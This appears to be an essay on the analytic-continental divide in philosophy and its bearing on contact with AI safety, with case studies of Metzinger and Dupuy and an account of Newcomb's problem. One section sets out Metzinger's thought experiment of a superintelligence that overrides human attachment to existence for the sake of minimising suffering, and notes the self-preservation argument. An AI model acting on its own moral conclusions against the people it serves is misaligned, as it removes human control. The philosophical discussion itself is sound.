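Most readers could sort a pile of recent papers into analytic and continental, but some philosophers are hard to place. Husserl's *Logical Investigations* is long and difficult, but it argues closely about logic, and on style alone it belongs nearer to Frege's work than to Derrida's. Wittgenstein, who is usually classed as analytic, wrote numbered remarks unlike anyone else's work in either tradition. Conant doubts that any formula could cover the whole analytic tradition, because it would be either too broad to be informative or too narrow to include every member.

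A LessWrong post about agent foundations provides a test closer to AI safety. Agent foundations is a branch of alignment whose researchers try to describe mathematically what an ideal agent is and how it would reason and choose. The writer, who had studied French thought at college before taking up alignment research, found that reading about agent foundations felt uncannily like being back in those courses, and compared it with the work of Jacques Lacan, a French psychoanalyst who presented his theory of the self in graphs and algebra-like symbols. In both, according to the post, authors argue through chains of metaphor, leave their assumptions unstated, and add mathematics that makes the result look more exact than it is. One of its examples is a series on "boundaries" by the alignment researcher Andrew Critch, which starts with an employee who keeps work separate from home life and ends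 with a formal definition built on Markov blankets, a device from probability theory for separating a system from its surroundings.

If style defines the two traditions and this writer is right about the style, the most mathematical part of alignment belongs with continental philosophy. That is hard to accept, because the field's founders argued over whether they were followers of Quine. In the comments on the post, one reader noticed that the writer accused the field of both too little rigour and too much formalism, complaints that would place it in opposite traditions. Another listed alignment researchers who do not write this way, such as Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, and added that analytic philosophers also start from thought experiments and rarely set out axioms. The writer granted that the French philosopher Alain Badiou builds his system on set theory.

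One person's impression shows that an informed reader can apply the stylistic definition in good faith and get an answer that hardly anyone would use to classify people, though it can't establish that agent foundations is obscure. The writer also used "continental" to criticize work for hiding its assumptions, much as Conant would predict. If agent foundations researchers do write a little like Lacan, this hasn't visibly led them to read him. Since similar style doesn't seem to produce contact, a difference in style is less likely to be what prevents it.

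### Counting arguments

One part of the stylistic definition can be measured. Williams put argument first among the marks of analytic philosophy, and another British philosopher, Anthony Quinton, wrote that continental philosophers rely on dramatic or even melodramatic utterance instead of sustained argument. Mizrahi and Dickinson, in *The Analytic-Continental Divide in Philosophical Practice*, tested this idea on 53,260 philosophical texts from the digital archive JSTOR.

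Mizrahi and Dickinson detected arguments by searching for pairs of words. One word in each pair marks an inference, such as "therefore", "hence" or "infer", and the other marks the type of argument. "Necessarily" and "certainly" stood for deductive arguments, whose premises are meant to guarantee the conclusion. "Probably" and "unlikely" stood for inductive arguments, whose premises are meant only to make the conclusion likely. "Best explain" and "account for" stood for abductive arguments, whose conclusion is meant to be the best explanation of the facts. Nine inference words and four type words gave 36 pairs for each type of argument. A program recorded whether each article contained a pair, in either order, with at most three words in between. The researchers repeated the search with gaps of up to six and up to ten words.

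Mizrahi and Dickinson compared six journals they classed as analytic, including *Mind* and *Analysis*, with six they classed as continental. With the three-word gap, an average of 11% of the articles in an analytic journal contained a deductive pair, compared with 9% in a continental one. The averages were 6% and 5% for inductive pairs, and 2% in both groups for abductive pairs. With the ten-word gap, they were 24% and 22% for deductive pairs, 16% and 12% for inductive pairs, and 5% in both groups for abductive pairs. None of the differences at three, six or ten words was statistically significant. Mizrahi and Dickinson concluded that their data do not support the idea that the traditions differ in the place they give to argument, though they also say that the data do not refute it.

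The result is good evidence against the crude claim that continental philosophers don't argue, but weak evidence that the two groups argue equally. The significance tests compared six journal averages with six others, so they had only twelve data points, drawn from 53,260 texts. Given how much the journals varied, the gap in deductive arguments at the three-word setting would have had to reach about five percentage points to count as significant, when the analytic average was only eleven percent. To the nearest percentage point, the analytic average was higher in seven of the nine comparisons and equal in the other two.

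The choice of journals is a more serious problem. One of the six continental journals is *Diderot Studies*, about an eighteenth-century writer who died long before the split. Another is the *Journal of Ayn Rand Studies*, about the American novelist who championed reason and capitalism, and whom few readers of Heidegger would consider a continental philosopher. A third, *The Pluralist*, invites papers from every philosophical perspective. That leaves three journals, on Nietzsche, Sartre and phenomenology, that most philosophers would call continental. The selection illustrates Conant's garbage bin. The analytic side has a milder version of the problem. One of the sample sentences that Mizrahi and Dickinson quote comes from a 1924 article in *The Journal of Philosophy*, published about a quarter of a century before the term "analytic philosophy" became common.

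Hogenbirk (2023), in *Detection of words versus good old counting*, objected instead that Mizrahi and Dickinson ignored repetitions, so an article with a single "therefore necessarily" counted for as much as one with twenty. Hogenbirk rebuilt their method to count every occurrence and applied it to 436 analytic and continental articles published between 2015 and 2021. Arguments, as Mizrahi and Dickinson had defined them, then appeared more often in the analytic articles. He traced part of the disagreement to their methodological choices.

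Hogenbirk's result bears more directly on the question, because Williams and Quinton were talking about how much weight argument carries, not whether an author ever writes "therefore". But his sample is small, and he kept the same word pairs, which pick up habits of phrasing and so miss authors who lead readers to a conclusion without announcing it. Both studies most likely show that analytic philosophers label their inferences more often, on average. That average difference does not help to classify individual philosophers, and sorting them by how often they label inferences would probably put Frege and the early Husserl together.

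### Whose books they read

In an earlier paper, *Philosophy, logic, science, history*, Crane proposed that we see analytic philosophy as a collection of texts, put together by history, that sets its main problems and concerns, rather than as a shared doctrine or method. On this view, analytic philosophers got their problems from Frege, Russell, Quine and their successors, while continental philosophers got theirs from Hegel, Husserl, Heidegger and others.

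Ancestry places the hard cases correctly, but it does so by looking at who later built on a philosopher's work. d'Agostini, citing Peter Simons's article on whose fault the rift was and whether it was avoidable, notes that scholars sometimes regard the Husserl of 1900 as almost an analytic philosopher. By 1905 Husserl had come to think of his work as transcendental, meaning that, like Kant, he was asking what makes experience and knowledge possible. But that change of mind did not make him the founder of a rival tradition. He is a continental philosopher mainly because Heidegger built on him, while Russell and Carnap built on Frege. Conant makes the same observation about the analytic side, whose founders could not have thought of themselves as founding the analytic tradition because it did not exist yet.

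Lee, Barta and Chan (2022) provide some evidence for the ancestral definition in a conference paper, *An Empirical Survey of the Analytic/Continental Divide*. They took articles from late 2020 in eight journals that they classed as analytic and six as continental, mostly going by the journals' own descriptions, and ranked the hundred most frequent terms in each group. "Phenomenology" came 13th in the continental list, "Hegel" 24th, "history" 26th, "Nietzsche" 31st and "Husserl" 45th, and none of these made the analytic list. The analytic list contained hardly any proper names. "Reasons" came 21st in it, and "argument", "evidence" and the letters p and q also appeared. Neither list contained Kant, Plato, Frege or Carnap.

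So continental authors write about named predecessors, while analytic authors write about reasons and cases without mentioning where their problems came from. The pattern fits Crane's idea and the complaint by Schuster and Woods that writers on existential risk never discuss the history of the word "existential". But the survey is rough. One of the six continental journals is, by its own description, a quarterly on modern literatures in languages other than English. Many continental journals also accept analytic papers, as Lee and colleagues admit. A journal with a stated interest in phenomenology will naturally print the word often, so part of the finding follows from how Lee and colleagues picked the journals.

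Defining the two traditions by ancestry also makes the split a poor explanation of their isolation from each other. If analytic philosophers are by definition the people who read Frege's successors, then calling them analytic doesn't explain why they ignore Heidegger. We still need to know why the reading lists diverged.

d'Agostini has an answer. She traces the lists to two upheavals, one started by Kant, who asked reason to examine its own powers and limits, and one started by Frege and Russell, who gave philosophers a new logic. Each tradition accepted one of them and ignored or misread the other. This is the best philosophical case for a real split, and it has a bearing on AI safety. Writers who model a superintelligent machine as an ideal reasoner take the standards of rationality as given, and followers of Kant and Hegel think that philosophers should start by questioning them.

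But the two sides have borrowed from each other, and the gap has not closed. Conant lists analytic philosophers who went back to Kant, such as P. F. Strawson and Wilfrid Sellars, and others who went back to Hegel, such as John McDowell and Robert Brandom. According to d'Agostini, the German critical theorists Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas began a fruitful dialogue with analytic philosophy in the 1970s, but the most typical analytic philosophers ignored them. She doubts that the two upheavals were ever truly incompatible. If philosophers can share so much subject matter and still not read one another, something other than their ideas must be helping to keep them apart.

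### A division of the profession

Daily Nous' *The Paradox of Analytic Philosophy's Success* compares the view in Crane's essay with that of Bill Blattner, a Heidegger scholar at Georgetown who regards the divide as a product of the profession's history. On this view, neither side has a philosophical essence. Departments, journals and syllabuses have historically been sorted into two sets, and students who go into one set stop reading the other.

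Signs of such a division are easy to find. Mizrahi and Dickinson quote the philosopher Simon Critchley, who noticed that job advertisements ask for "Continentalists" and that publishers put continental philosophy on special pages, usually near the back of the catalogue. They also quote the analytic philosopher Neil Levy, who wrote in 2003 that members of each camp read and respond almost exclusively to their own side. D'Agostini recalls that in the late twentieth century anyone who wanted a full bibliography on a topic had to consult two reference works, one mainly analytic and one mainly continental, with little or no overlap. A reader of Daily Nous remembered a friend at Yale who majored in philosophy at the same time as his sister and had no courses in common with her.

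The social account also explains why both labels are so loose, since people can maintain a boundary without defining it as long as they roughly agree on who is outside. Another reader, Kevin Harrelson, wrote that thirty years ago his continental teachers called almost every English-speaking philosopher outside their own circle "analytic". Each side seems to have had a catch-all label for the other.

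Christoph Schuringa takes this approach much further. In *A social history of analytic philosophy* (2025), he argues that only social history can explain the tradition's lasting power. His stated aim is an "ideology critique" in the manner of Marx, showing how ideas that look neutral serve a social order. *On Writing a Social History of Analytic Philosophy* (2025) adds that analytic philosophers are unusually resistant to such treatment because they hardly think of their philosophy as having a history. Crane does not go so far. He agrees that analytic philosophy's success in universities must be explained mostly by history, and he thinks Schuringa's book is a serious attempt to understand why some questions became central and others did not. But he also thinks the tradition developed a distinctive way of thinking.

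*A Just-So Story* (2025), a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, is more sceptical. The reviewer was a student in France in the early 1970s, when only a handful of people there took any interest in analytic philosophy, and heard from Marxist teachers, including Louis Althusser, that it was the dominant ideology of capitalism. The reviewer could not see how logic or the theory of meaning might serve that purpose. This is a fair objection to explaining the content of a philosophy by its politics, but not to the more modest claim that departments and journals keep two groups of philosophers apart, which is all the divide explanation needs.

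### Whether a vague label can be a cause

None of these definitions draws a clean line, but one could argue that we don't need one. Glock, whose view d'Agostini reports, compares analytic philosophers to members of a family, who have overlapping resemblances but no single feature they all share. d'Agostini prefers to treat the labels as ideal types that real people fit to varying degrees, and suggests that two matching features, especially canon and style, are enough to classify someone. By that rule, Nick Bostrom is clearly analytic, while Eliezer Yudkowsky is roughly analytic by canon but doubtful by style. Most philosophers would be easy to classify, and a study of contact with AI safety could leave out those who aren't.

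A vague category can also have effects. Booksellers would struggle to define literary fiction, but shelving novels under that heading changes which ones customers find. Philosophers may likewise pass over someone's job application, leave her off a reading list, or ignore her book because they consider her continental, even if they cannot say what makes her so.

A bookseller's categories affect customers only through how the books are shelved. Similarly, the analytic–continental split can keep a philosopher away from AI safety only if people act on it when they hire, cite, invite, fund or read. The rival explanations rely on these same actions as causes. If a Levinas scholar has never met an alignment researcher because no university near any of them would hire her, the hiring explanation already accounts for what happened. The divide explanation can add that the search committee preferred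 analytic candidates. This is informative about whom the committee turned away, but it isn't a competing account of why she never met an alignment researcher.

If this is correct, it makes little sense to treat the split and hiring as rival explanations of the isolation, because evidence for one is not evidence against the other. The useful comparison is still between philosophers who differ only in tradition, since any remaining gap in their contact with AI safety would be due to the split alone.

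### The objection from training

The strongest reply is that this argument doesn't explain where search committees and readers got their preferences, and the obvious source is their education. Levy (2003), in *Analytic and Continental Philosophy*, thought that earlier writers had described the differences in style correctly but hadn't explained them. His explanation uses the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's idea that scientists in a mature field work within a paradigm, a set of shared problems, methods and model solutions that students absorb in training. Levy argues that analytic philosophers work within a paradigm, while continental philosophers share far fewer presuppositions and methods. That would explain the short papers, since authors don't have to introduce a problem their readers already know.

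Crane's essay supports the objection as well. In a passage that the philosophy blog Leiter Reports reprinted in 2025, also under the title *Bloodless Pedantry*, he says that understanding the point of philosophical questions requires knowing which texts philosophers are reading, which texts their teachers thought most important, and how those teachers told them to read. For example, two new lecturers might pick up Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". One has spent a term on the Repugnant Conclusion and sees at once which puzzle Bostrom is dealing with, while the other has spent it on *Being and Time* and can't see why anybody would add up lives. If neither has sat on a committee or met anyone from the Bay Area, their training alone explains which of them finishes the paper.

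This objection is partly right, because tracing an effect through an intermediate step doesn't rule out an earlier cause. Smoking kills people by causing lung cancer, among other diseases, and we don't treat smoking and cancer as rival explanations of a death. In the same way, two kinds of training could cause both the hiring and the reading. The split still doesn't compete with the other explanations, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it has no effect.

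The objection supports only a fairly narrow explanation, though. It makes the cause a set of courses and reading lists, which vary between departments and over time, so the effects should vary too. A continental department that taught decision theory would produce readers of Bostrom, while an analytic department that taught only the philosophy of language might not. Crane's point about texts also applies within the analytic tradition. An analytic specialist on reference or perception with no background in population ethics may find "Astronomical Waste" as odd as the Heideggerian does.

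Training also fits AI safety's founders unevenly, since Bostrom had it and Yudkowsky had none. Agent foundations doesn't obviously have a paradigm either. The LessWrong writer defended the comparison with continental philosophy on this ground, saying that analytic philosophers can rely on established terms and arguments, while readers of agent foundations have to work out the assumptions themselves. By Levy's criterion, then, some of the most philosophical work in AI safety is closer to the continental side, and the shared education of analytic philosophers can't be what unites that work.

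Philosophers who trained in one tradition and then took jobs among colleagues from the other could separate the effects of training from those of colleagues and institutions. If training is decisive, someone who trained on Husserl's texts and now works among decision theorists should remain as indifferent to AI safety as her former classmates. If colleagues and institutions are decisive, her reading should become more like her colleagues'. The anecdotes in the Daily Nous discussion are mixed. Harrelson found analytic philosophy mysterious when he met it in graduate school, but says that one gets the hang of it after a few years of reading. A commenter from a department that specialises in continental philosophy had watched young purists from the two camps try to understand each other, and reported that they made no progress unless both were willing to engage with unfamiliar ideas.

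## Thomas Metzinger and Jean-Pierre Dupuy

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, studied in Frankfurt, where critical theory began, but became an analytic philosopher. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher, takes many of his problems from Hans Jonas and Henri Bergson and works on them partly with game theory. Both have written about the end of humanity, and both have had opportunities for contact with the AI safety field that most philosophers in Europe lack. Metzinger reportedly helped found an effective altruist organisation, and Dupuy has taught at Stanford for decades. The analytic–continental split explains their cases poorly, because Metzinger is an analytic philosopher working in Europe and Dupuy is hard to place on either side.

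### From Frankfurt to the philosophy of mind

Metzinger held a chair in theoretical philosophy at the University of Mainz until 2019. He told Marshall in *all about the ego tunnel*, an interview for the magazine 3:AM, that he entered the Frankfurt department with strong sympathy for Jürgen Habermas and the Frankfurt School. But he found their followers conceptually unclear, self-important and not radical enough, and he almost dropped out. He changed his mind in a seminar on Descartes, when a young lecturer pointed out that if the mind has no spatial properties, there is no place where it could act on the brain.

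Metzinger then wrote a thesis on the mind–body problem "from U.T. Place to Jaegwon Kim". Place was a British philosopher who argued in the 1950s that consciousness is a process in the brain, and Kim was an American who asked how mental events could cause physical ones. Through the thesis Metzinger became deeply involved in what he calls Anglo-Saxon analytical philosophy of mind, and he has worked in that field ever since. His best-known theory is that the brain builds a model of the whole organism, and that the organism identifies with what the model represents because it can't recognise the model as a model. He worked on this with neuroscientists who used virtual reality to give people illusions about where their bodies are. He told Marshall that consciousness research now needs young philosophers with a solid training in mathematics.

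Metzinger is therefore analytic in both the philosophers he draws on and his style. His first department was better known for continental philosophy, which is slight evidence that early training doesn't determine what a philosopher later reads, although his thesis amounted to a second training.

Metzinger's connection with effective altruism is less well documented. His online biography describes him as a co-founder of the German Effective Altruism Foundation. The host of a podcast by the Sentience Institute, which tries to widen the circle of beings people care about, introduced him in the same words, probably taken from the biography. Caviola also claims to be a co-founder, and a former director, in *effective altruism*, a page on his own website. None of these sources is a founding document. There is little reason to doubt Metzinger's claim, but it doesn't show whether he ran anything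 or mainly lent his name.

The foundation, Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus, was a charitable association in Berlin that is no longer active. It supported the Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity that studies how to reduce suffering connected with advanced AI. Metzinger shares this concern, and a researcher at the Center wrote the fullest reply to his work on superintelligence.

### A seat in Brussels

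From 2018 to 2020 Metzinger belonged to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, whose 52 members wrote ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. In his Sentience Institute interview, he said the group refused even to consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. He said many members saw it as science fiction and a worry for eccentrics in Oxford and California, and several AI professors threatened not to sign the document if it mentioned AGI or superintelligence. By his account, the group responded to artificial consciousness in the same way.

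Metzinger blamed industrial lobbying. In his view, companies didn't want the public to fear AI, because that could ruin future markets, and politicians gained nothing by raising a subject that sounded odd. He concluded that political institutions barely respond to risks that lie too far ahead, such as AGI, or to risks he calls epistemically indeterminate, such as artificial consciousness. A risk is epistemically indeterminate when nobody knows whether it will ever materialize.

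If the story is accurate, the analytic–continental split played no part in this example of European isolation from AI safety. Computer scientists objected to the subject itself, while Metzinger, the philosopher, wanted to include it. But this is only Metzinger's account. Other members might reply that they had a short deadline and a brief to write about existing systems, and that leaving out AGI was a sensible way to finish.

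### The case for a moratorium

Metzinger's main proposal about AI concerns what people might do to machines. In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) called for a global ban until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He argues that nobody should risk increasing the amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons, especially when the increase could be dramatic and irreversible. Conscious machines might suffer, and because software is easy to copy, there could be far more of them than there have ever been people. Scientists can't calculate the risk because they have no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals. He concludes that taking such a large risk without being able to calculate it is unethical.

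He adds that biological evolution has already caused one such explosion of suffering, and that engineers should not start another. He would pair the ban with a research programme to reduce the ignorance that justifies it. Metzinger begins that research by listing four conditions that any system must meet to suffer. One is consciousness, and another is a conscious model of itself, without which it couldn't experience the suffering as its own. If engineers could reliably block one of the conditions other than consciousness, they could build a conscious machine that doesn't suffer, and the ban could end early.

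Metzinger said in the interview that his proposal would only withhold resources from people who say they want to build conscious machines or don't care whether they do, and that he did not want to stop machine learning. He said at least four groups of researchers had told him more or less bluntly that they would build such machines if they could. He also said he would never expect any government to act on the idea, and that he had raised it so that others could start a systematic discussion.

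Analytic philosophers would recognise every part of this. Metzinger takes up Peter Singer's principle that equal suffering deserves equal consideration. Singer is an Australian utilitarian whose work inspired many effective altruists. Metzinger also refers readers to Magnus Vinding, a writer on suffering-focused ethics, for the claim that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. A footnote cites a remark that Vinding made to him personally, which is a sign that the two are acquainted.

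### A machine that recommends non-existence

Metzinger (2017) had come closer to AI safety's usual subject in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, an essay for the website Edge. Anti-natalists hold that coming into existence is bad for a person, and that people should therefore stop having children. Metzinger imagined a superintelligent machine that reaches this view for good reasons.

1. A superintelligence surpasses humanity in every domain, including moral reasoning, and people accept it as an authority on ethics.
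2. The machine is benevolent. It respects human interests and the values its makers gave it, so there is no alignment problem.
3. It discovers that the lives of sentient creatures contain much more suffering and frustration than the creatures can notice, because evolution has built self-deception into their nervous systems.
4. It finds that suffering differs in kind from happiness. Suffering brings an urgent need for change, and people already feel that helping someone in pain matters more than making a contented person happier. It infers that their values, once made consistent, give priority to minimising suffering.
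5. It knows that nobody can suffer from not existing.
6. It concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth, sees that people are too attached to existing to accept this, and decides to act benevolently.

Metzinger calls the attachment in the last step "existence bias", the tendency to do almost anything to stay alive, whether or not it is rational. He stresses that he offers the scenario only to show that such a machine can be described without contradiction, not as a prediction, and that he assigns it no probability. He notes that anti-natalists usually want people to stop having children, not to kill anyone, but he expects that humanity would declare war on the machine anyway.

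In the field's basic argument, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky worried about a machine whose goals differ from ours because its makers failed to specify them well. Metzinger assumes that the makers succeeded. Any danger from his machine arises because it takes human values more seriously than people do. He also doubts that a rational machine would cling to existence, whereas according to the basic argument, almost any final goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. The two views are compatible, since a machine that preserves itself only as a means to its goal would stop doing so once its survival no longer served that goal.

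The argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 5. Step 3 is an empirical claim, and Metzinger admits that it might be false, or that people might make it false with meditation, drugs or neurotechnology, though he adds that wild animals would still suffer. Step 6 doesn't follow from step 5 alone, even though step 5 looks undeniable. A total utilitarian can agree that nobody suffers from not existing and still count the missing happiness as a loss. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" depends on that loss. Metzinger's machine ignores it because step 4 has already put suffering first. It is also odd to speak of the best interest of beings who will never have interests if the machine succeeds. These are familiar disputes in analytic population ethics, and in the story Metzinger calls the machine "the best analytical philosopher that has ever existed".

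### Who answered him

The most substantial response from people who work on AI risk came from Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk. In *A reply to Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, he agreed that existence bias is a useful idea and that reducing suffering may well matter more than creating happiness, but objected that the scenario leaves out how the machine learned ethics.

Metzinger denies that there are moral facts for a machine to discover. His machine merely makes people's existing intuitions consistent. Gloor replied that the result then depends on instructions its makers have to choose. If they tell it to infer people's values from their choices, it would count going on living as a value, since nearly everyone chooses it, and could never find that this was a bias. (Most of the alignment papers that Smart and colleagues read rely on people's choices in much this way.) If the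 makers instead ask what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, somebody has to pick one of the many ways to make a person's conflicting wishes consistent. If the machine reached anti-natalism and couldn't persuade people by argument, its conclusion might only reflect its makers' instructions.

Gloor therefore thought the essay raises the question of whether the people giving the instructions should allow for an answer they would hate, because moral views have had terrible blind spots before, or rule it out from the start and treat the wish to exist as not open to argument. He preferred a cooperative project with broad support, in which AI helps people with different values reach a compromise. That would probably exclude universal anti-natalism but leave room for Metzinger's alternative, in which technology abolishes suffering in the living.

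Gloor engaged seriously with Metzinger, criticising the weakest point of his argument and giving him credit where he agreed. Others have taken up Metzinger's work more lightly. Beckers, a philosopher who works on AI, lists him with Bostrom and a paper by Gloor and Kaj Sotala among those who consider the harm people might do to an AI. Mlsbt (2021), in *The problem of artificial suffering*, summarised the moratorium paper at length for the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and judged that the argument holds on most broadly consequentialist theories, whether or not they give priority to suffering. Outside this circle, the moratorium has drawn criticism. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that the call rests on a category error and describes Metzinger as predicting an explosion of human-like suffering. That description is doubtful,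 since he wrote that machines might suffer in ways nobody could understand, and he argued from the risk of an explosion rather than a prediction of one.

Metzinger seems to have reached the part of AI safety closest to his own concerns and acquaintances, though a few responses can't show how well the whole field knows him. Most of the responses concern suffering and machine consciousness, with little about keeping control of AI, and the best one came from a charity that his foundation supported. He and Gloor also cite the same writer on suffering, Brian Tomasik, who co-founded the institute that became the Center on Long-Term Risk.

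Contact in the other direction was looser. In the interview, Metzinger vaguely remembered an argument that intelligent machines will always want to improve themselves and will compete with people for scarce resources, and he asked the host who had made it. The host suggested Yudkowsky. The argument is one of the two claims on which AI safety's basic case depends. A memory slip in conversation proves little, and Metzinger's 2017 essay mentions machines with goals incompatible with human survival as a well-known problem. Still, the slip suggests that someone can have analytic training, sit on a relevant expert group and belong to effective altruism without following the alignment literature closely.

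### Dupuy's fixed catastrophe

Dupuy came to philosophy from mathematics. He studied at the École Polytechnique, the French state's elite engineering school, and founded its philosophical research centre in 1982. Since 2001 he has written mainly about catastrophes, including nuclear war and climate change. His central book, *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), was not translated into English for some twenty years, but he presented its main idea in English at a Stanford conference in 2005, in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*. The idea, which he calls enlightened doomsaying, is that people should treat a future catastrophe as a fixed fact, and look back at the present from the time after it, in order to avert it.

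Dupuy opened with the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity even odds of surviving the century, and the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Scholars of existential risk start with the same warnings, and Rees later co-founded a centre at Cambridge to study it, but Dupuy's argument then diverged from theirs.

Dupuy starts from the work of Hans Jonas, a German philosopher and former student of Heidegger. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas argued that modern technology requires a new ethics concerned mainly with the future. Dupuy restates Jonas's problem as a dilemma. When technologies could have enormous consequences, people have to judge them by those consequences, so they have a duty to foresee them. But the same technologies set off processes so complex that nobody can foresee where they will lead. Since nobody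 has a duty to do the impossible, the duty seems both to exist and not to exist. Dupuy accepts Jonas's view that resolving the dilemma requires changing our metaphysics, in this case our picture of time.

People usually deal with an unknown future by assigning probabilities to it. In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes separately distinguished risk, where observed frequencies yield a probability, from uncertainty, where there is no basis for one. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage made the distinction seem unnecessary. He showed that if a person's choices are coherent in certain ways, we can describe them as having a probability for every event, including events that have never happened. These probabilities are subjective because they describe the chooser's state of mind. Bostrom relies on them when he compares a one-percentage-point reduction in the probability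 of extinction with a delay of ten million years.

Dupuy rejects this treatment for catastrophes that can happen only once. He argues that subjective probability treats all uncertainty as a lack of knowledge that more research might fix, whereas in these cases the uncertainty comes from how the world works. He gives three reasons. Ecosystems absorb abuse without visible harm until they cross a threshold and collapse, so the warning comes too late. Technical systems amplify small early accidents until the results look inevitable. And nobody can predict an event that depends on future knowledge, since predicting that knowledge would mean already having it. For example, if investors learned the day a bubble would burst, it would burst at once.

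A follower of Savage can reasonably answer that subjective probabilities are useful precisely where there are no frequencies, and that a person who refuses to state one will still act as though some outcomes were more likely than others. The tipping points and feedback loops are reasons to spread one's probabilities widely, but they don't show that one can do without them. Dupuy himself also introduces a number later in the argument.

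Dupuy thinks belief is a bigger obstacle than probability. People fail to act on catastrophes because they can't believe in them, even when the evidence is plain. "We do not believe what we know," he writes. Bergson recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible, and that once it came he was struck by how easily it had become real. Dupuy infers that a catastrophe looks impossible until it happens and inevitable afterwards. If people prevent it, it still looks impossible, so their effort seems wasted.

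He therefore contrasts two pictures of time. In the familiar "occurring time", the future branches like a decision tree, and a disaster that people prevent remains something that could have happened. In "projected time" there is one fixed future. People act on what they expect, and the fixed future is the one in which their actions produce what they expected. Dupuy's example is postwar French economic planning, as the economist Roger Guesnerie described it. The planners tried to agree on an image of the future that was desirable, and credible enough to make people bring it about.

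Doomsaying needs the reverse, an image so repulsive and credible that people prevent what it shows, and this seems self-defeating. If people believe the catastrophe is coming and prevent it, the prediction was false, and the catastrophe can't have been the fixed future. Dupuy's solution is to add "barring an accident" to the maxim. The fixed future then contains the catastrophe as an accident, with a very small probability ε. He says this small chance of failure is the reason deterrence works with probability 1 − ε. If ε were zero, the catastrophe would have no place in the future and nobody would fear it.

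It is hard to tell whether this is coherent. Dupuy compares ε to probabilities in quantum mechanics, and refers readers elsewhere for the technical argument. A sceptic could drop the metaphysics and keep the practical advice, which is to imagine the disaster as certain and work backwards. But the problem Dupuy is trying to solve, how a prediction can take account of its own effect on what it predicts, also has a precise form in decision theory.

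### Newcomb's problem

The American philosopher Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969. A player is offered a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already filled the boxes, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone.

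One argument treats the player's choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Let *p* be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the player makes. A player who takes one box gets the million whenever the predictor is right, so the expected value is 1,000,000*p*. A player who takes both gets $1,000 when the predictor is right and $1,001,000 when it is wrong:

1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*

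Taking one box is better when 1,000,000*p* exceeds this amount, which happens when *p* is greater than 0.5005, so the predictor only needs to be slightly better than a coin toss. With 90% accuracy, taking one box yields $900,000 on average and taking both yields $101,000.

The other argument rests only on what the choice can cause. The player can't change what is already in the boxes. Taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't, so the player is $1,000 better off either way. Evidential decision theorists accept the first argument because they judge an act by what one would expect on learning that one had done it, while causal decision theorists accept the second because they judge an act by what it brings about.

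In *Temps et rationalité*, Dupuy (1994) defended the evidential side over a wide range of cases, including Max Weber's paradox about the Calvinists. The Calvinists believed God had already decided who would be saved, yet they worked hard and prospered to see signs that he had chosen them. They acted as though they had power over the past and observed themselves from outside. Dupuy argued that this was rational, though many economists would disagree.

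Two decades later, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, gave a different diagnosis. They hold that both kinds of player are rational but disagree about a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a player has chosen one box and found the million. Those who take both boxes hold the prediction fixed, so they think that if she had taken both, she would have left with $1,001,000 and the predictor would have been wrong. Those who take one box think the predictor would have foreseen that choice too, so she would have left with $1,000. She does not change the past on either view. Fourny and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers have reached no consensus about the problem.

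### Trust between perfect predictors

The same disagreement appears in games where people move in turn. Peter decides whether to trust Mary. If he doesn't, both get nothing. If he does, Mary decides whether to cooperate or betray him.

| Peter | Mary | Peter's payoff | Mary's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't trust | No move | 0 | 0 |
| Trusts | Betrays | −1 | 2 |
| Trusts | Cooperates | 1 | 1 |

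Game theorists normally solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last move. If Mary gets to move, she gets 2 by betraying Peter or 1 by cooperating, so she betrays him. Peter foresees this and doesn't trust her, because he would get −1 if he did and 0 if he didn't. Both get 0, although both would have preferred to get 1.

Fourny and colleagues assume instead that the players predict each other perfectly and that everyone knows the outcome in advance. They eliminate any outcome that would not happen if the players knew it in advance. If Peter knew that Mary would betray him, he would refuse to trust her, since 0 is better than −1, so betrayal cannot be the known outcome. Two outcomes remain, and Peter compares 0 for not trusting with 1 for trusting. He trusts Mary, she cooperates, and each gets 1. Fourny and colleagues call this result the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium.

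Mary could reason the same way. If she were going to betray Peter, he would have foreseen it, and she would not now have a move to make. Fourny and colleagues say that she "forbids to herself" the betrayal as an illogical move.

They prove that every finite game has exactly one such equilibrium, and that no other outcome is better for both players, provided that the game has no chance moves, players always know what has happened so far, and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. Dupuy had conjectured all of this in 2000. The effect is larger in longer games. In one, a referee puts dollars on a table one at a time, and two players take turns choosing whether to take the pot and end the game or let it grow. By backward induction, the first player takes the first dollar. In a slightly modified version, where the player who doesn't take the pot also gains as the game goes on, perfect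 predictors leave the pot until the end.

The standard objection is that Peter has already trusted Mary when she moves, so a rational player would betray him and take the payoff of 2. This is the argument for taking both boxes. Fourny and colleagues would answer that Mary's reasoning is no less rational given her assumption about Peter. It is harder to say whether anyone ever has good grounds for that assumption. Real people predict each other imperfectly, and the proof covers only perfect prediction among players who all know that the others reason in the same way.

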